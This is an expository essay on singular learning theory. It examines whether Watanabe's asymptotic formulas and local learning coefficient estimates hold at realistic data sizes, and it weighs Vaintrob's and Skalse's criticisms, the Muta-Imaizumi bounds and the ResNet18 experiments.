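For the language model Pythia 31M, the estimated probability that a random initialization lands in the trained network's region is about 1 in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. The estimated volume fell quickly at the start of training and then more smoothly. Another experiment compared two image classifiers, one trained to perform badly on a separate set of images. This poisoned network had the larger estimated volume for much of training, but its volume fell below the normal network's at around 30,000 steps, about when its losses on the validation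 images and the separate set diverged strongly. The method can therefore distinguish between networks without requiring them to be at a minimum of the training loss, although their true volumes are unknown.

The estimated volumes grew approximately as the cutoff to the power $d/2$, as they would for a loss that is quadratic in every direction. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the divergence may be less singular than the training loss, or that the Gaussian measure hides flat directions. The sampling method could also produce this result. If the divergence is quadratic along every sampled direction, each distance $r$ is proportional to the square root of the cutoff, so $r^d$ grows as the cutoff to the power $d/2$. This happens even if half of the directions are flat, because a random direction in a high-dimensional space almost never lies within the flat subspace. Scherlis and Belrose propose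 checking the volumes by combining SGLD samples at a series of temperatures, which would be slower but might be accurate enough to serve as a reference.

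## How much data do the asymptotic formulas need?

Watanabe's theorems keep the model fixed and let the sample size $n$ grow without limit. Practitioners train networks with millions to trillions of parameters on finite datasets, and usually enlarge the network and the dataset together. Watanabe's formulas for the loss of the Bayesian prediction have a remainder of $o_p(1/n)$, which becomes small compared with $1/n$ as $n$ grows, but this notation does not specify how large $n$ must be.

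### The size of the neglected terms

With a million examples, $\log n$ is 13.8 and $\log\log n$ is 2.6. If $\lambda = 1$ and $m = 2$, the $\log\log n$ term of the free energy penalty is 19 percent of the size of the $\log n$ term. At $10^{12}$ examples it is still 12 percent, and it falls below 5 percent only at about $10^{39}$.

The bounded remainder can be much larger, because it is bounded only as $n$ changes and can grow with the number of parameters. Suppose that the loss is quadratic with curvatures $h_1, \ldots, h_d$, and that the prior is Gaussian with variance one around the optimum. Ignoring sampling noise, the penalty is

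$$-\log\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log(1 + nh_i).$$

Watanabe's leading term is $\frac12\log n$ per parameter, which is 6.9 for a million examples. If every curvature is $10^{-4}$, the actual penalty is 2.3 per parameter. The difference is the correction term, which is bounded as $n$ grows but comes to about −4.6 million in a network with a million parameters.

Lower-order terms also affect which regions of weight space the posterior favors. Suppose regions $A$ and $B$ have the same minimum loss, but $A$ has a learning coefficient lower by 1 and lower-order terms whose sum is higher by 20. The posterior favors $B$ until $n$ reaches $e^{20}$, about 485 million. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) applies the theory to learning computer programs. It expects some of the lower-order terms to be significant in that setting and treats the learning coefficient as a starting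 point.

Researchers disagree about how serious this is for networks. In the discussion below *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, an essay on theories of very wide networks, one commenter guesses that Bayesian networks usually generalize correctly at a smaller $n$ than the leading terms need to dominate. Another replies that asymptotic expansions often work well in applied mathematics, and that only experiments can show where they are valid. The first commenter answers that heuristic estimates and solvable cases can also help show this.

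### Directions that are almost flat

The loss $K = (w_1^2 + hw_2^2)/2$ with $h = 10^{-8}$ is a solvable case. Both curvatures are positive, so $\lambda = 1$, as it is for every $h > 0$. But moving $w_2$ from 0 to 1 raises the loss by only $5 \times 10^{-9}$, and a million examples are too few to distinguish $w_2 = 0$ from $w_2 = 1$.

The table shows the apparent exponent (the rate at which the penalty above grows with $\log n$) and the value the LLC estimator would return with $\beta = 1/\log n$ and $\gamma = 1$.

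| Examples | Apparent exponent | LLC estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $10^6$ | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| $10^8$ | 0.750 | 0.526 |
| $10^{10}$ | 0.995 | 0.906 |
| $10^{12}$ | 1.000 | 0.999 |

Until $n$ reaches about $10^8$, the model behaves as if it had a single parameter. The estimate changes at a larger $n$ than the apparent exponent does, because the factor $1/\log n$ reduces the weight of the data about twentyfold.

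With many curvatures of different sizes, there may be no range of $n$ in which the exponent is constant. For a quadratic loss the estimator gives

$$\hat\lambda = \frac12\sum_{i=1}^d \frac{n\beta h_i}{n\beta h_i + \gamma}.$$

Directions with curvature well above $\gamma/(n\beta)$ contribute about $1/2$ each, and much flatter directions contribute almost nothing. If $h_i = i^{-\alpha}$ with $\alpha > 1$, replacing the sum by an integral gives

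$$\hat\lambda \approx \frac{\pi}{2\alpha\sin(\pi/\alpha)}\left(\frac{n\beta}{\gamma}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

until the parameters run out. For $\alpha = 2$, $\gamma = 1$ and a million parameters, the estimate is about 211 with $10^6$ examples, 1,830 with $10^8$ and 16,000 with $10^{10}$. The exact $\lambda$ is 500,000. Even with $3 \times 10^{13}$ examples, when $n\beta$ times the smallest curvature equals $\gamma$, the estimate reaches only 79 percent of that.

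The free energy also follows a different law. With the same curvatures, the penalty is close to $\frac{\pi}{2}\sqrt n$. For a million examples this is about 1,570, while $\lambda\log n$ is 6.9 million. Because the penalty grows as $\sqrt n$, the excess loss of the Bayesian prediction falls roughly as $n^{-1/2}$ instead of $1/n$. If $\alpha$ is below 1, the estimate at first grows in proportion to $n\beta$.

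### Vaintrob's objection

In *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*, Dmitry Vaintrob argues that realistic networks are generally outside the range where Watanabe's expansion is accurate. He accepts the theorems and, for this argument, Bayesian learning as a model of training, but he doubts that an expansion around a singularity explains what researchers measure at finite $n$.

He argues in part that almost any small change to a singular loss makes it nonsingular. The limit depends on the true population loss, but researchers usually find singularities in an idealized version of it, such as one where sigmoids reproduce a polynomial exactly. He therefore expects the true limit to be that of a regular model, apart from small corrections due to the architecture.

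These corrections come from exact symmetries, which hold for any data. In the simplest design, an attention head depends on its query and key matrices only through their product, so multiplying one by an invertible matrix and the other by the inverse does not change the head's output. With a model width of 768 and a head width of 64, the two matrices have 98,304 weights in total, and 4,096 of those dimensions are redundant. The matrix of second derivatives therefore never has full rank, and the true limit is not exactly regular.

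But the symmetries are a small part of the degeneracy that we could detect with the theory. If we treat the product as a linear map fitted by squared error, Aoyagi's exact results for linear networks give $\lambda$. The symmetry lowers $\lambda$ from 49,152, which is half the parameter count, to 47,104. If the best product were exactly zero, $\lambda$ would be 24,064. As Vaintrob argues, this larger reduction depends on an exact property of the data.

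The fragility matters less at finite $n$, because detecting a small perturbation takes many examples. In the earlier network with output $w^2x$, the learning coefficient is $1/4$ for a true slope of zero and $1/2$ for a small positive slope $\delta$. The two cases become distinguishable only when $n$ is around $1/\delta^2$. For $\delta = 0.001$, the singular model remains a good description up to about a million examples.

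Vaintrob also writes that guaranteeing the singular prediction can take a number of examples exponential in some power of the parameter count. He gives no proof, but a linear network with $d$ layers and one unit per layer shows how this can happen. Its output is $w_1w_2\cdots w_dx$, the true slope is zero, and the weights are uniform between −1 and 1. For inputs of unit variance, the excess loss is $(w_1\cdots w_d)^2/2$, so $\lambda = 1/2$ and $m = d$.

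The quantity $-\log|w_i|$ has an exponential distribution with mean one, so the product of the weights is typically around $e^{-d}$. The volume law applies only to tolerances far below the square of this, $e^{-2d}$, so $n$ must be much larger than $e^{2d}$, which is about $10^{87}$ for $d = 100$. With a million examples, nearly every setting of the weights is practically optimal, and the true penalty is almost zero. The formula's two leading terms give −253, but the penalty can't be negative because the excess loss is never negative.

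Vaintrob acknowledges that worst-case requirements often do not matter in practice, so he asks which learning problems a singular approximation describes well at realistic $n$. He gives two examples where he thinks it fails.

### Modular addition

In the first of these problems, a network learns to add two numbers modulo a prime $P$. Vaintrob relies on a mean-field calculation, which replaces the interactions among neurons with an average that each neuron responds to separately. His description matches *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023), which analyzes the Bayesian posterior of networks with one hidden layer. The paper supports some of his claims better than others.

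| Vaintrob's claim | Support in the paper |
|---|---|
| Each neuron's input weights are an independent draw from one distribution | Derived in the limit of many neurons and small output weights |
| Experiments confirm the predictions | Ensembles of 200 trained networks, but for a different task |
| The leading free energy is a numerical integral for each neuron | A plausible consequence of independence, while the main results concern weights and outputs |
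| The prediction holds until $n$ is exponential in the number of neurons | Results for a joint limit, in which width and data grow at set rates |

The trained ensembles consisted of networks with at least 700 hidden units that learned a cubic polynomial. For modular addition, Rubin and colleagues solved equations numerically, with 1,000 neurons and $P = 401$. Their data included all $P^2$ pairs of numbers, and they added a sixth-power weight penalty that separates the Fourier components of the weights. They cite another researcher's experiments as consistent with their solution.

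The calculation does not contradict Watanabe's theorems, because it takes a different limit. Consider $N$ independent neurons, each with one weight $w$, a Gaussian prior of variance one and an excess loss of $w^4/4$. The learning coefficient of the whole model is $N/4$. Let $t$ be the factor that multiplies the excess loss in the posterior. If $t$ stays at 1 while $N$ grows, $t$ times the mean excess loss is about $0.133N$, so it never approaches $N/4$. It does approach $N/4$ if $t$ grows while $N$ stays fixed. Rubin and colleagues hold a comparable measure of interaction strength fixed as the network grows, so their limit is like the one with $t$ fixed.

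Vaintrob stresses that the leading term in modular addition is not a rational number, whereas $\lambda$ is always rational. That alone is weak evidence against a singular description, because an estimate at finite $n$ need not be rational even when its limit is. He also says no small set of values dominates the distribution of a neuron's weights, except in certain limits. The paper's exact results hold in one such limit, where each neuron fluctuates around one of a few values. So the example shows that a single singularity need not govern the free energy of a wide network, but neither work tests how well Watanabe's formula predicts the free energy of a trained network.

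### Low-rank factorization

Vaintrob considers his other example particularly damaging. In it, a two-layer linear network learns to factor a weight matrix taken from a real network. LoRA similarly represents changes to a weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices. He reports that the bulk of such a matrix's singular values roughly follow a power law, $s_i = i^{-\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between about 0.3 and 0.5. To apply the singular theory, one would treat all values beyond some cutoff $i_0$ as zero and the rest as large. He claims that this fails to predict even how the free energy grows with $n$, but he says he is "blackboxing a lot of math" and does not publish a derivation there.

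The claim about the cutoff is easy to verify. For $\alpha = 0.4$, the 100th singular value is only 0.4 percent larger than the 101st, so no amount of data could make one clearly visible while leaving the other negligible.

We can also estimate how many singular values we can detect from $n$ examples. Suppose the matrix is 1,000 by 1,000, the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and each output has independent noise of variance one. The error in the estimated matrix then has a largest singular value of about $2\sqrt{1000/n}$. With 10,000 examples, only 3 of the true singular values exceed this. With 100,000 examples, 55 do, and with a million, nearly all do. The effective rank keeps rising over this range, which supports Vaintrob's objection. However, for a $d$-by-$d$ matrix with this spectrum, detecting nearly all the singular values takes about $4d^{1.8}$ examples, which grows as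 a power of the width, not exponentially in the number of parameters.

The claim about the free energy is harder to assess. For a $d$-by-$d$ matrix of rank $r$ and a hidden layer of width $H \ge r$, with $H \le d$, the exact result for linear networks is

$$\lambda = \frac{(H + r)(4d - H - r)}{8},$$

plus $1/8$ if $H + r$ is odd. As $r$ goes from 0 to $H$, this increases by a factor of at most 2. A wrong cutoff therefore cannot change the leading coefficient by more than that. A larger failure would have to come from the finite-$n$ corrections, as in the power-law example above, and Vaintrob would need to publish the calculation before anyone could judge its size.

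### Reading the estimate at a chosen scale

An estimate can be useful even if it is far from any limit. Write $t = n\beta$ and, ignoring sampling noise, let $Z(t) = \int e^{-tK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw$, where $\varphi$ now includes the localizing Gaussian. The quantity that the LLC estimator measures is then

$$\hat\lambda(t) = t\,\mathbb{E}[K] = -\frac{d\log Z(t)}{d\log t}.$$

This identity holds at every $t$. $Z(t)$ is roughly the volume of weights with excess loss below $1/t$, so $\hat\lambda(t)$ is approximately the number of extra bits needed to locate the low-loss region when the tolerance $1/t$ is halved. The exact $\lambda$ gives this number only for extremely small tolerances.

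On this reading, the estimate of 0.5 for the nearly flat loss is correct at the scale of a million examples, even though $\lambda = 1$. Integrating $\hat\lambda(t)/t$ from 0 to $n$ gives the whole penalty, $-\log Z(n)$. Estimates at many values of $\beta$ therefore contain more information about a learner with finite data than the limit does. The estimate is meaningful only together with the values of $n\beta$ and $\gamma$, so researchers need to report them.

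Comparing this estimate with the variance-based one described earlier is a way to detect drift with scale without changing $n$. The variance-based estimate is

$$t^2\,\mathrm{Var}(K) = \hat\lambda(t) - \frac{d\hat\lambda}{d\log t}.$$

The two estimates agree when the exponent is constant. In the power-law example with $\alpha = 2$ and a million data points, the mean gives 211 but the variance gives 105. A gap like this would show that the measurement has not reached a stable exponent.

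Vaintrob proposes using physical terms such as free energy, susceptibility and heat capacity for these measurements, because the terms don't imply that a singularity is responsible for the measured values. He thinks much of the empirical work done under the name of singular learning theory is valuable and does not need the singular limit. The scaled variance above is a heat capacity, with $K$ as the energy and $1/t$ as the temperature. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* likewise describes $\lambda$ as the specific heat at low temperature.

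*Singular Fluctuation as Specific Heat in Bayesian Learning* (2025) identifies the singular fluctuation $\nu$ with the curvature of the free energy in inverse temperature. The size of this curvature at $\beta = 1$ equals Watanabe's $\nu$ when the model is correct, but not in general. In the earlier example of $N(\mu, 1)$ fitted to data with variance $\sigma^2$, it is $1/2$ for every $\sigma^2$, while Watanabe's $\nu$ is $\sigma^2/2$.

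### What large-model estimates resolve

In Chen and Murfet's theory, a pair of tokens that reliably occur together has a strength equal to the square root of its probability. Raising $\beta$, which they use to control resolution, lets rarer pairs contribute to the estimate. They write that little work has studied the effect of varying $\beta$ in transformers, except to choose sampler settings.

For Pythia-6.9B, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters, they report $n\beta = 10$ and $\gamma = 300$, with chains of 100 steps. By the quadratic formula, a direction needs curvature well above 30 to contribute close to $1/2$. If most curvatures are below this, the estimate measures the loss's curvature at a coarse scale and gives little information about $\lambda$.

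Their main theorem bounds how much an estimate changes when weak patterns disappear from the data. With these settings, the bound is

$$\frac{10QA}{30 - M} + 20B,$$

where $M$ limits how fast the gradient changes, $Q$ limits how fast the loss changes, and $A$ and $B$ measure the model's sensitivity to the weak patterns. They consider $Q < 10$ reasonable for large language models. The bound requires $M < 30$, but a small ResNet in another study had a largest curvature of about 150, and they found no measurements for large transformers.

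The condition on $M$ limits how $\lambda$ can be interpreted. If no curvature exceeds 30, every direction in the quadratic formula contributes less than $1/4$. The theorem therefore applies only where localization is too strong for any direction to contribute its full $1/2$. It also holds only for sufficiently large $n$, with no explicit threshold. Finally, it compares two estimates with each other, not an estimate with the exact learning coefficient.

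### Tests with varying amounts of data

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* compared SGLD with a full-gradient sampler on a small ReLU network, at dataset sizes from 100 to 100,000. Their estimates agreed at every size. But both samplers target the same distribution at each $n$, so this agreement does not show whether either estimate had reached $\lambda$.

The calibration on deep linear networks is a stronger test, because the estimates matched the exact coefficients even when there were far more parameters than inputs. So the number of examples does not always have to exceed the number of parameters, let alone grow exponentially with it.

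But those networks are an unusually easy case for the asymptotic theory. The experimenters drew the entries of the true weight matrices from a standard Gaussian and then reduced the rank of some matrices. The target therefore has some singular values that are exactly zero, while most of the others are large. Vaintrob's objection is about spectra without such a gap. Repeating the experiment with power-law singular values, at several values of $n$ and $\beta$, would test the objection by showing whether the estimates level off, and at what value.

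### A bound for every sample size

Some results need no limit. The function $-\log\int e^{-nK_n}\varphi\,dw$ is concave in $K_n$, so by Jensen's inequality its expected value is at most its value at the mean, $K$. Since the free energy is also the sum of the losses from predicting each example in turn, we get

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=0}^{n-1}\left(\mathbb{E}[G_i] - L(w_0)\right) \le -\frac1n\log\int e^{-nK(w)}\varphi(w)\,dw \le \varepsilon - \frac{\log V(\varepsilon)}{n}$$

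for every $n$ and every $\varepsilon > 0$. Here $G_i$ is the loss of the Bayesian prediction after $i$ examples, and $V(\varepsilon)$ is the prior volume with excess loss below $\varepsilon$. The bound requires independent data and finite averages, but not realizability, relatively finite variance or an analytic loss.

In the power-law example with a million parameters and a million examples, the middle expression is about 0.0016. Replacing the integral with $\lambda\log n$ would give 6.9, which is useless as a bound. The small value comes from the volume of weights at the scale of $1/n$ and cannot be inferred from the exact learning coefficient of 500,000. The bound covers the average over all predictions up to $n$, so it does not establish the $\lambda/n$ formula for the last prediction. It also applies to the averaged Bayesian prediction, not to a single network trained by SGD.

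## Do the theorems explain why trained networks generalize?

Networks with more weights than training examples often predict new data well. The boldest claim for singular learning theory is that singularities explain this by lowering $\lambda$. Consider a network with 500,000 weights trained on 50,000 images from ten classes. If it were a regular model, and we assumed the formula $\lambda/n$ held, its excess loss would be $d/(2n) = 5$, while guessing uniformly among the ten labels gives a loss of 2.3. With $\lambda = 100$, the excess loss would be 0.002.

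Watanabe's theorems alone do not establish this claim. It also needs the following to be true.

- $\lambda$ is small for networks trained on natural data. Singularity alone guarantees only that it is at most $d/2$.
- The lowest population loss $L(w_0)$ is also small.
- The dataset is large enough for the formula to apply, which Vaintrob doubts for realistic networks.
- The variance condition holds.
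- A network found by SGD predicts about as well as the Bayesian average.

### Skalse's criticism

In *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, Joar Skalse (2023) makes an objection about inductive bias, a learner's preference among functions that fit the training data equally well. The objection would stand even if networks were perfect Bayesian learners. He thinks gradient descent is similar enough to Bayesian sampling for this purpose.

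For a Bayesian learner, this preference comes from the prior over weights and the parameter-function map, which maps each setting of the weights to the function it computes. Watanabe's theorems hold for almost any prior and any analytic map, so they can't show that a network prefers the functions that suit real tasks. Skalse calls the generalization result "a kind of Bayesian sleight of hand". The result guarantees good predictions relative to the learner's implicit prior, which helps only if that prior matches the problems we face.

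Skalse also argues that generalization is puzzling only when data are scarce. For plentiful data, he cites a classical theorem about the VC dimension $D$, the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. A learner that minimizes training error comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best classifier in its class after roughly $D/\varepsilon^2$ examples. For $D$ of one million and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this is on the order of 100 million examples. A commenter objected that networks perform far better than such bounds guarantee, and Skalse replied that he meant only the limit of infinite data.

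### Checking the 15-parameter polynomial

Skalse illustrates the objection with a learner that fits polynomials of degree four:

$$f(x) = \theta_1x^4 + \theta_2\theta_3x^3 + \theta_4\theta_5\theta_6x^2 + \theta_7\theta_8\theta_9\theta_{10}x + \theta_{11}\theta_{12}\theta_{13}\theta_{14}\theta_{15}.$$

The learner sees one data point, $(1, 1)$. The functions $1$, $x$, $x^2$, $x^3$ and $x^4$ all fit it, and the constant is intuitively the best guess. But Skalse says that $x^4$ has the lowest learning coefficient, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged. He concludes that this learner favors complex functions and should generalize worse than an ordinary polynomial fit. His first version had the products in the opposite order, which favored the constant, and he reversed them after a commenter noticed.

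We can check the claim with the volume law. Suppose the inputs take at least five different values, the noise is Gaussian, and each weight ranges from −2 to 2. The excess loss is then within constant factors of the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own weights, so the five volume exponents add.

If a coefficient is a product of $k$ weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k$ and should be zero, its squared error is $(\theta_1\cdots\theta_k)^2$, which has exponent $1/2$ and multiplicity $k$. If the coefficient should be 1, the correct weights form a smooth surface, with exponent $1/2$ and multiplicity 1. The exponent is $1/2$ in both cases, so $\lambda = 5/2$ for all five functions and only the multiplicity differs.

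| True function | $\lambda$ | $m$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x^4$ | 5/2 | 11 |
| $x^3$ | 5/2 | 10 |
| $x^2$ | 5/2 | 9 |
| $x$ | 5/2 | 8 |
| $1$ | 5/2 | 7 |

So $x^4$ does not have a lower learning coefficient than the constant. An ordinary polynomial with five free coefficients also has $\lambda = 5/2$, so the ten extra weights don't change the leading term of the error. The claim also fails if $(1, 1)$ is the only data point, because the loss depends only on $f(1)$, which is linear in $\theta_1$. The weights that fit therefore form a smooth surface with exponent $1/2$ everywhere.

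But Skalse is right that the learner is biased toward $x^4$. If the weights are uniform between −2 and 2, a product of five of them is within 0.1 of zero with probability 0.32 and within 0.1 of one with probability 0.019. The prior therefore gives about 17 times as much probability to polynomials whose coefficients are all within 0.1 of those of $x^4$ as to polynomials equally close to the constant 1. This bias comes from the parameter-function map. In the free energy, it appears in the multiplicity and the bounded remainder, which can matter most when data are scarce. The corrected example is arguably stronger than the original, because the learner has a clear bias that $\lambda$ does not reflect at all.

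Making all the weights in each product equal is a small change that also makes the learning coefficients differ. The polynomial's coefficients become $\theta_1$, $\theta_2^2$, $\theta_3^3$, $\theta_4^4$ and $\theta_5^5$. A coefficient $\theta^k$ contributes $1/(2k)$ to the learning coefficient if it should be zero and $1/2$ if it should be one. The learning coefficient is then 1.14 for $x^4$ and 1.54 for the constant. Lau and colleagues make the same point with a one-parameter mixture of two functions, constructed partly in response to Skalse. In their example, a simple function such as the identity has a higher learning coefficient than a complex one such as a random lookup table.

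Skalse gives a second example, against the idea that the most singular points dominate the posterior. For the loss $\min(|x|, |y|)$ on the square from −1 to 1, the best weights lie on the two axes, as they do for $x^2y^2/2$. But for large $n$ the posterior is spread evenly along the axes, with about 10 percent of it within 0.1 of the origin in both coordinates. For $x^2y^2/2$ the share is 39 percent at a million examples and continues to rise. He attributes the difference to the kinks in the loss, and notes that ReLU networks have kinks too. However, kinks alone do not prevent the posterior from concentrating at the origin, since it does so for the loss $|xy|$, which also has kinks. The loss of the earlier network $a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(bx)$ likewise depends on the product $ab$ where its unit is active.

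### Replies and concessions

Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied that $\lambda$ depends on the data distribution, the prior and the map from parameters to distributions, so the theory does not ignore the map. He considers $\lambda/n$ a satisfying answer to how Bayesian learners generalize, comparable to the VC dimension but for the average case instead of the worst case. He accepted that practitioners use SGD and usually ask about other things, such as finite samples. He suggested retitling the essay to say that deep learning researchers want something other than what the theory currently provides.

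Forré and Skalse are both right in different senses, because the theorem accounts for the map from parameters to functions through $\lambda$ but doesn't determine $\lambda$ for a network trained on photographs. Forré's version, in which the distance to the true distribution itself shrinks like $\lambda/n$, also requires the model to contain that distribution.

In the comments on Skalse's essay, Daniel Murfet separated two puzzles. The first is how models with so many parameters can generalize, given that the BIC penalizes each parameter. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to solving this, apart from open questions about the infinite-data limit, the gap between SGD and the posterior, and the variance condition. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on natural data. He wrote that existing results are far from explaining this. But he added that Watanabe's formula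 for the loss of a posterior draw at least reduces the question to why $L(w_0)$, $\lambda$ and the singular fluctuation $\nu$ are small. Skalse agreed that this reduction is relevant and nontrivial, and said Murfet had expressed his criticism better than he could have.

Murfet also argued that $\lambda$ measures how much information it takes to improve weights that are already nearly optimal, not the total volume of a region. The total volume enters the free energy only through the bounded remainder. Murfet is right, and this explains why a 17-fold difference in volume can leave $\lambda$ unchanged in the polynomial example.

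Murfet accepted that introductory essays had led readers to think the theory explained why neural networks generalize. Skalse criticized one titled *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*. Liam Carroll, who wrote another called *Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor*, defended his title as ambiguous and said that hardly anyone knew the theory at the time. Skalse accepted that Watanabe's theorems are true and nontrivial, called his own polynomial "definitely pathological", and said that low $\lambda$ is almost certainly associated with simplicity in neural networks. But he maintained that establishing this link requires facts about networks that the theorems do not supply.

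Lau and colleagues later agreed with him on the main point. They write that a bias toward low LLC cannot by itself explain why networks prefer simple functions, because the LLC measures complexity relative to the model. They suggest the LLC might depend less on the model in neural networks, where the weights seem to act more like source code than tuning constants, but they leave the question for future work.

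Another commenter on the essay tried to fill this gap with an example. Suppose a network with three hidden units generates the data and a network with four learns from them. The learner can switch off its spare unit in many ways, which lowers $\lambda$. Nagayasu and Watanabe's bound for ReLU networks makes this argument precise, since for bounded inputs it depends on the size of the network that generates the data, not the size of the learner. Skalse objected that the argument assumes the network's bias matches the world. The commenter replied that it assumes only that small networks describe the world well. Skalse considered the two assumptions equivalent if networks favor functions that small networks can compute, and he thought that condition was not hard to justify. Under either assumption, singularities help only if a small network can approximate the data well, and the theorems can't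 establish that.

Skalse's own explanation is also incomplete. He holds that a network with random weights computes a function $f$ with probability of roughly $2^{-k(f)}$, where $k(f)$ is the length of the shortest program for $f$, and that SGD approximately samples from the weights that fit the data. A commenter pointed out that half of this holds for almost any learner. We can describe $f$ by first describing the parameter-function map and then halving the weight space repeatedly until only the weights that compute $f$ remain. If $P(f)$ is their share of the space, this takes about $\log_2(1/P(f))$ bits, so

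$$k(f) \le \log_2\frac{1}{P(f)} + c, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad P(f) \le 2^{\,c-k(f)},$$

where $c$ depends on the map. Complex functions therefore get little volume in any learner with a simple map, including one that fits polynomials. But the inequality also allows simple functions to get little volume, as the constant does in Skalse's polynomial. Neither account explains why networks give a large volume to so many of the simple functions that matter in practice.

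### What holds without a posterior

Some results about $\lambda$ do not require a Bayesian learner. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, prove that at any local minimum $w_*$ of the population loss,

$$\mathrm{rank}\,H(w_*) \le 2\lambda(w_*),$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives and $\lambda(w_*)$ is the LLC. The rank is the number of independent directions in which the loss curves upward, and researchers have used it as a measure of a network's effective dimension. The only assumption about the loss here is that it is analytic.

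The volume law explains why. If the loss curves upward in $r$ directions, then with the other coordinates fixed, it grows at least quadratically in those directions around its lowest point. The weights with excess loss below $\varepsilon$ therefore fill a volume of at most order $\varepsilon^{r/2}$, so $\lambda \ge r/2$. This version of the argument requires only continuous second derivatives, so it also applies to a ReLU network wherever its population loss is that smooth.

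Together with the upper bound derived earlier for minima in the interior, this gives

$$\frac{r}{2} \le \lambda \le \frac{r}{2} + \frac{d-r}{4}.$$

For a million weights and a rank of 1,000, $\lambda$ lies between 500 and 250,250. So $\lambda$ can be large even when few directions curve, although a small $\lambda$ does guarantee that few directions curve.

Muta and Imaizumi compared estimated LLCs with Hessian eigenvalues in small networks whose true function was zero. With GELU activations, twice the estimate was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. With ReLU, the results did not clearly support the theorem. One likely reason is that some of the chosen hidden units had incoming weights of exactly zero, so they always received zero, the point where ReLU is not differentiable.

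Their second theorem concerns the gap between population loss and training loss. It considers all weights within a distance $\delta$ of a global minimum $w_0$ and bounds a covering number, which is the number of loss functions needed to approximate the loss function of every such weight to within a tolerance $\tau$ on every example. A small covering number limits how large a gap sampling error can create between the two losses, whichever of these weights the learner chooses.

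The theorem makes three assumptions. The loss is analytic in both the data and the weights. The model contains the best possible predictor, which for the usual losses means that $q$ is realizable. The covariance of the gradient across examples at $w_0$ is at most a constant times $H(w_0)$, which rules out directions where individual losses change to first order while the average loss stays flat to second order. For negative log likelihood the covariance condition follows from realizability. Moving along a flat direction inside the ball then changes each example's loss by at most order $\delta^2$. For tolerances above that level, we only need to cover the $r$ curved directions:

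$$N(\tau) \le \left(1 + \frac{2A}{\tau - C\delta^2}\right)^{2\lambda(w_0)} \quad\text{for } \tau > C\delta^2.$$

The constant $A$ limits how fast the losses change along the curved directions. From this they derive that, with probability at least $1 - e^{-n\eta^2/(2B^2)}$, every $w$ in the ball satisfies

$$L(w) \le L_n(w) + 96\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda(w_0)AB}{n}} + C\delta^2 + \eta,$$

where $B$ is the largest possible loss. Since the bound covers all weights in the ball at once, it applies to a network trained by SGD, or by any other method, if the trained weights lie in the ball.

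This falls well short of a guarantee for SGD. No theorem shows that SGD ends within $\delta$ of a global minimum of the population loss, and real data are almost certainly unrealizable. The term $C\delta^2$ does not shrink as $n$ grows. The square-root term is also large. With $\lambda = 100$, 50,000 examples and $A = B = 1$, it is about 6, although the loss can't exceed 1. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 180 million examples.

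The learning coefficient isn't essential to this bound either. The proof first obtains the rank $r$ as the exponent and then replaces it with the larger number $2\lambda$, so keeping $r$ would give a bound at least as tight.

One of the paper's examples also shows that the LLC at a point doesn't determine how well the network there generalizes. A linear network with five inputs, hidden layers of three and two units, and one output computes the zero function whenever one of its layers is zero. For the weights the paper considers, its LLC formulas give 1 if only the last layer is zero, $3/2$ if only the middle one is, and $5/2$ if only the first is. (The paper prints $1/2$ for the last-layer case, which would contradict its rank theorem.) All three networks make identical predictions, so they have the same training and test losses. Their LLCs differ because they have different sets of neighboring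 networks.

### The ResNet18 experiments

Lau and colleagues found that lower LLC estimates went with better generalization in a realistic network. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and varied the learning rate, batch size and momentum one at a time. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum each went with lower LLC estimates and higher test accuracy. The training loss fell to zero in most runs, so it couldn't be used to tell these settings apart, but the LLC estimates could. Repeating the learning rate and batch size runs with momentum gave similar results. Stronger weight decay (L2 regularization) also lowered the estimates.

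This is useful evidence that the estimates track something relevant to generalization, but it does not test the $\lambda/n$ law.

| | The $\lambda/n$ law | ResNet18 experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Learner | Average over the posterior | Single networks trained by SGD |
| Error | Excess log loss | Test accuracy |
| Complexity | Exact global $\lambda$ | Local estimates of unknown accuracy |
| Lowest population loss | The same $L(w_0)$ throughout | May differ between the regions where runs end |
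| Amount of data | Error falls as $1/n$ | Fixed dataset |

The law predicts how much the loss changes with $\lambda$, but the experiments establish only the direction of the relationship. Suppose two networks differ only on 1 percent of test images, which one misclassifies and the other labels correctly with near certainty. Each of these images adds at least $\log 2$ to the first network's loss, so its average loss is higher by at least 0.007. For the law to explain this with 50,000 training examples, $\lambda$ would have to differ by about 350. A correlation between LLC estimates and accuracy cannot show whether the differences in $\lambda$ are the right size. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calibrate the ResNet estimates because the true values are unknown, and they recommend comparing only relative values.

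Training settings could also affect the LLC estimate and accuracy separately. A higher learning rate keeps gradient descent out of sharply curved minima, which can lower the LLC estimate at finite $n$ even if the exact exponent stays the same. It might also improve accuracy for another reason, such as leading SGD to a region with lower population loss. Lau and colleagues write that it is unknown whether the link between the learning coefficient and generalization holds outside the Bayesian setting.

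No one seems to have published a test of the law for networks trained by SGD since 2025. Muta and Imaizumi compare LLC estimates with Hessian eigenvalues, not test loss. Scherlis and Belrose come closer to a test by comparing a normal image classifier with one poisoned to generalize badly, but they measure volumes instead of learning coefficients.

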